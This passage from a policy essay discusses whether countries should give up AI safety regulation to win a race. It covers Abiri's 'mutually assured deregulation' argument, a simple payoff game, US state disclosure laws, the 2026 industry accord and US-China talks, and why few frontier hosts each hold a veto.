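Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It reflects the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He identifies three assumptions behind it and disputes them all.

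Abiri doubts that a lead in AI would last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that drops its safeguards therefore gains a few months at most. He also questions whether regulation slows developers much, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. Finally, he denies that racing makes a country safer. He says weaker oversight gives its enemies tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and later pushes everyone to deploy systems they can't control. If every country deregulates to get ahead, all of them become more vulnerable, which he calls mutually assured deregulation.

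His point about the cost of rules is convincing for testing and documentation, and research on pollution havens gives it some support. It can't be right for a cap on growth, which is meant to slow the firm down. The narrowing gap is also less reassuring than it looks, because a small difference in test scores could still matter if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. And if dangerous abilities spread within months, one country's restraint won't keep them out of the world for long.

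The strongest argument against a country holding back alone is that it still faces the danger from its rivals' systems but has given up the income, the expertise and perhaps the military means to deal with it. The country may also lose influence over later rules, since rivals have less reason to bargain with a state that has no frontier developers.

A simple game shows what the disagreement depends on. Two large states each decide whether to host a dangerous AI project. A state that hosts alone gains $10 billion, and if both host, each gains $5 billion. If either state hosts, both suffer $20 billion in expected harm, and we assume for now that a second project adds no further harm. The table shows the result for one state, in billions of dollars.

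| | The other state refuses | The other state hosts |
|---|---|---|
| This state refuses | 0 | −20 |
| This state hosts | −10 | −15 |

If its rival refuses to host, this state should refuse too. If its rival hosts, this state suffers the harm anyway and may as well take the 5 billion. Either joint restraint or a race can therefore last, though both states prefer restraint. This state should hold back as long as it thinks its rival's chance of hosting is below two in three. To do so, it needs to trust or inspect its rival, but no one needs to bribe or punish it.

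If a second project adds as much danger as the first, hosting alongside the other state costs this one 35 billion, while refusing costs it 20 billion, so refusing is better whatever the other does. This is close to Abiri's picture. But if falling behind also causes more than 15 billion in strategic harm, such as military weakness, this state should race.

Much of the argument about AI races is about how much falling behind matters and how great the danger is, and nobody can measure either well. Abiri's claim that leads don't last implies that falling behind matters little. People who expect AI to automate AI research think falling behind could matter a great deal, though many of them also think the danger is much greater than their opponents do.

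### Rules that spread upwards

There has been some movement in the other direction in the United States. California, home to most of the leading American developers, had the most to lose if they left. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed a narrower one, which Anthropic supported, in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

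New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, then amended it to match California's more closely. It applies from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same approach. This looks more like harmonisation than a race to the bottom, and it happened while the federal government was trying to stop the states.

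One reason is that relocating wouldn't help a developer much, since a company that leaves San Francisco for Austin still wants customers in California and New York. The laws also cost companies of this size little to obey, and their similar wording lowers that cost further. None of them caps a system's growth or requires a developer to hold capital, so they show only that states can agree on disclosure, which is easier than agreeing on limits like these.

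### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026, AI companies themselves began asking for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

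Anthropic's choice of what to do alone fits the game above. A company loses little by letting evaluators in if its rivals refuse, but it could lose a lot by slowing down alone, so Anthropic is waiting for the others before it slows down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also vowed that week never to "stifle" AI. In early October he chose Jay Clayton to lead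 a new "Super Intelligence Force".

The accord covers most of the leading American developers, so hiring an auditor does not put any of them at a disadvantage to another signatory. It does not bind developers in China or AI-run firms built on open-weight models. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may deter violations while the president cares about the accord.

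A few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, and regular talks that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement, China called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the agreement, under which the next exchange was due by November.

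The talks set no limits, but they are relevant to the part of the problem shown in the game, where each state has to guess what the other is doing. A government that hears promptly about an accident in its rival's laboratory has a little less reason to assume the worst. A real limit would also require some way for the two states to check each other's data centres, which neither has agreed to.

### A few hosts, each with a veto

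Very few countries can host the training of a frontier model, because it takes well over a hundred thousand advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce expertise. The leading developers are American and Chinese, which in some ways makes agreement easier. Two governments can negotiate without a conference of 150 countries, and each can watch the other closely, so cheating is harder to hide than it would be among many countries.

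Suppose a limit works only if every state that can train frontier models joins, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of joining. The chance that all of them join is 64 per cent with two such states and about 11 per cent with ten. It would therefore be better to agree on a limit before more states can train these models.

But a small number also makes each state harder to replace. When a small haven refuses the minimum tax, other governments collect the money and the system still works. If the United States or China refused a limit on frontier training, the other would have little reason to keep to it, and no third country could compensate. Each in effect has a veto, national champions that will ask it to use that veto, and enough trade to punish smaller countries that try to go ahead without it.

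The two powers could do much to limit havens if they agreed. Between them they have most of the leading AI companies and large cloud operators, and the United States has strong control over the supply of advanced chips. A threat to trade only with certified countries would be serious if both took part. A Gulf state or a small island that wanted to host an agent above the agreed size would have trouble finding the hardware.

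Limits on smaller agents don't benefit from this concentration, because almost every country can host them. Dozens of governments would have to cooperate on a licence or capital requirement for AI-run freight brokers, and many of them would gain from refusing and suffer little of the harm. A state that wants such limits would do better to control these agents' access to its own customers than to wait for a treaty.
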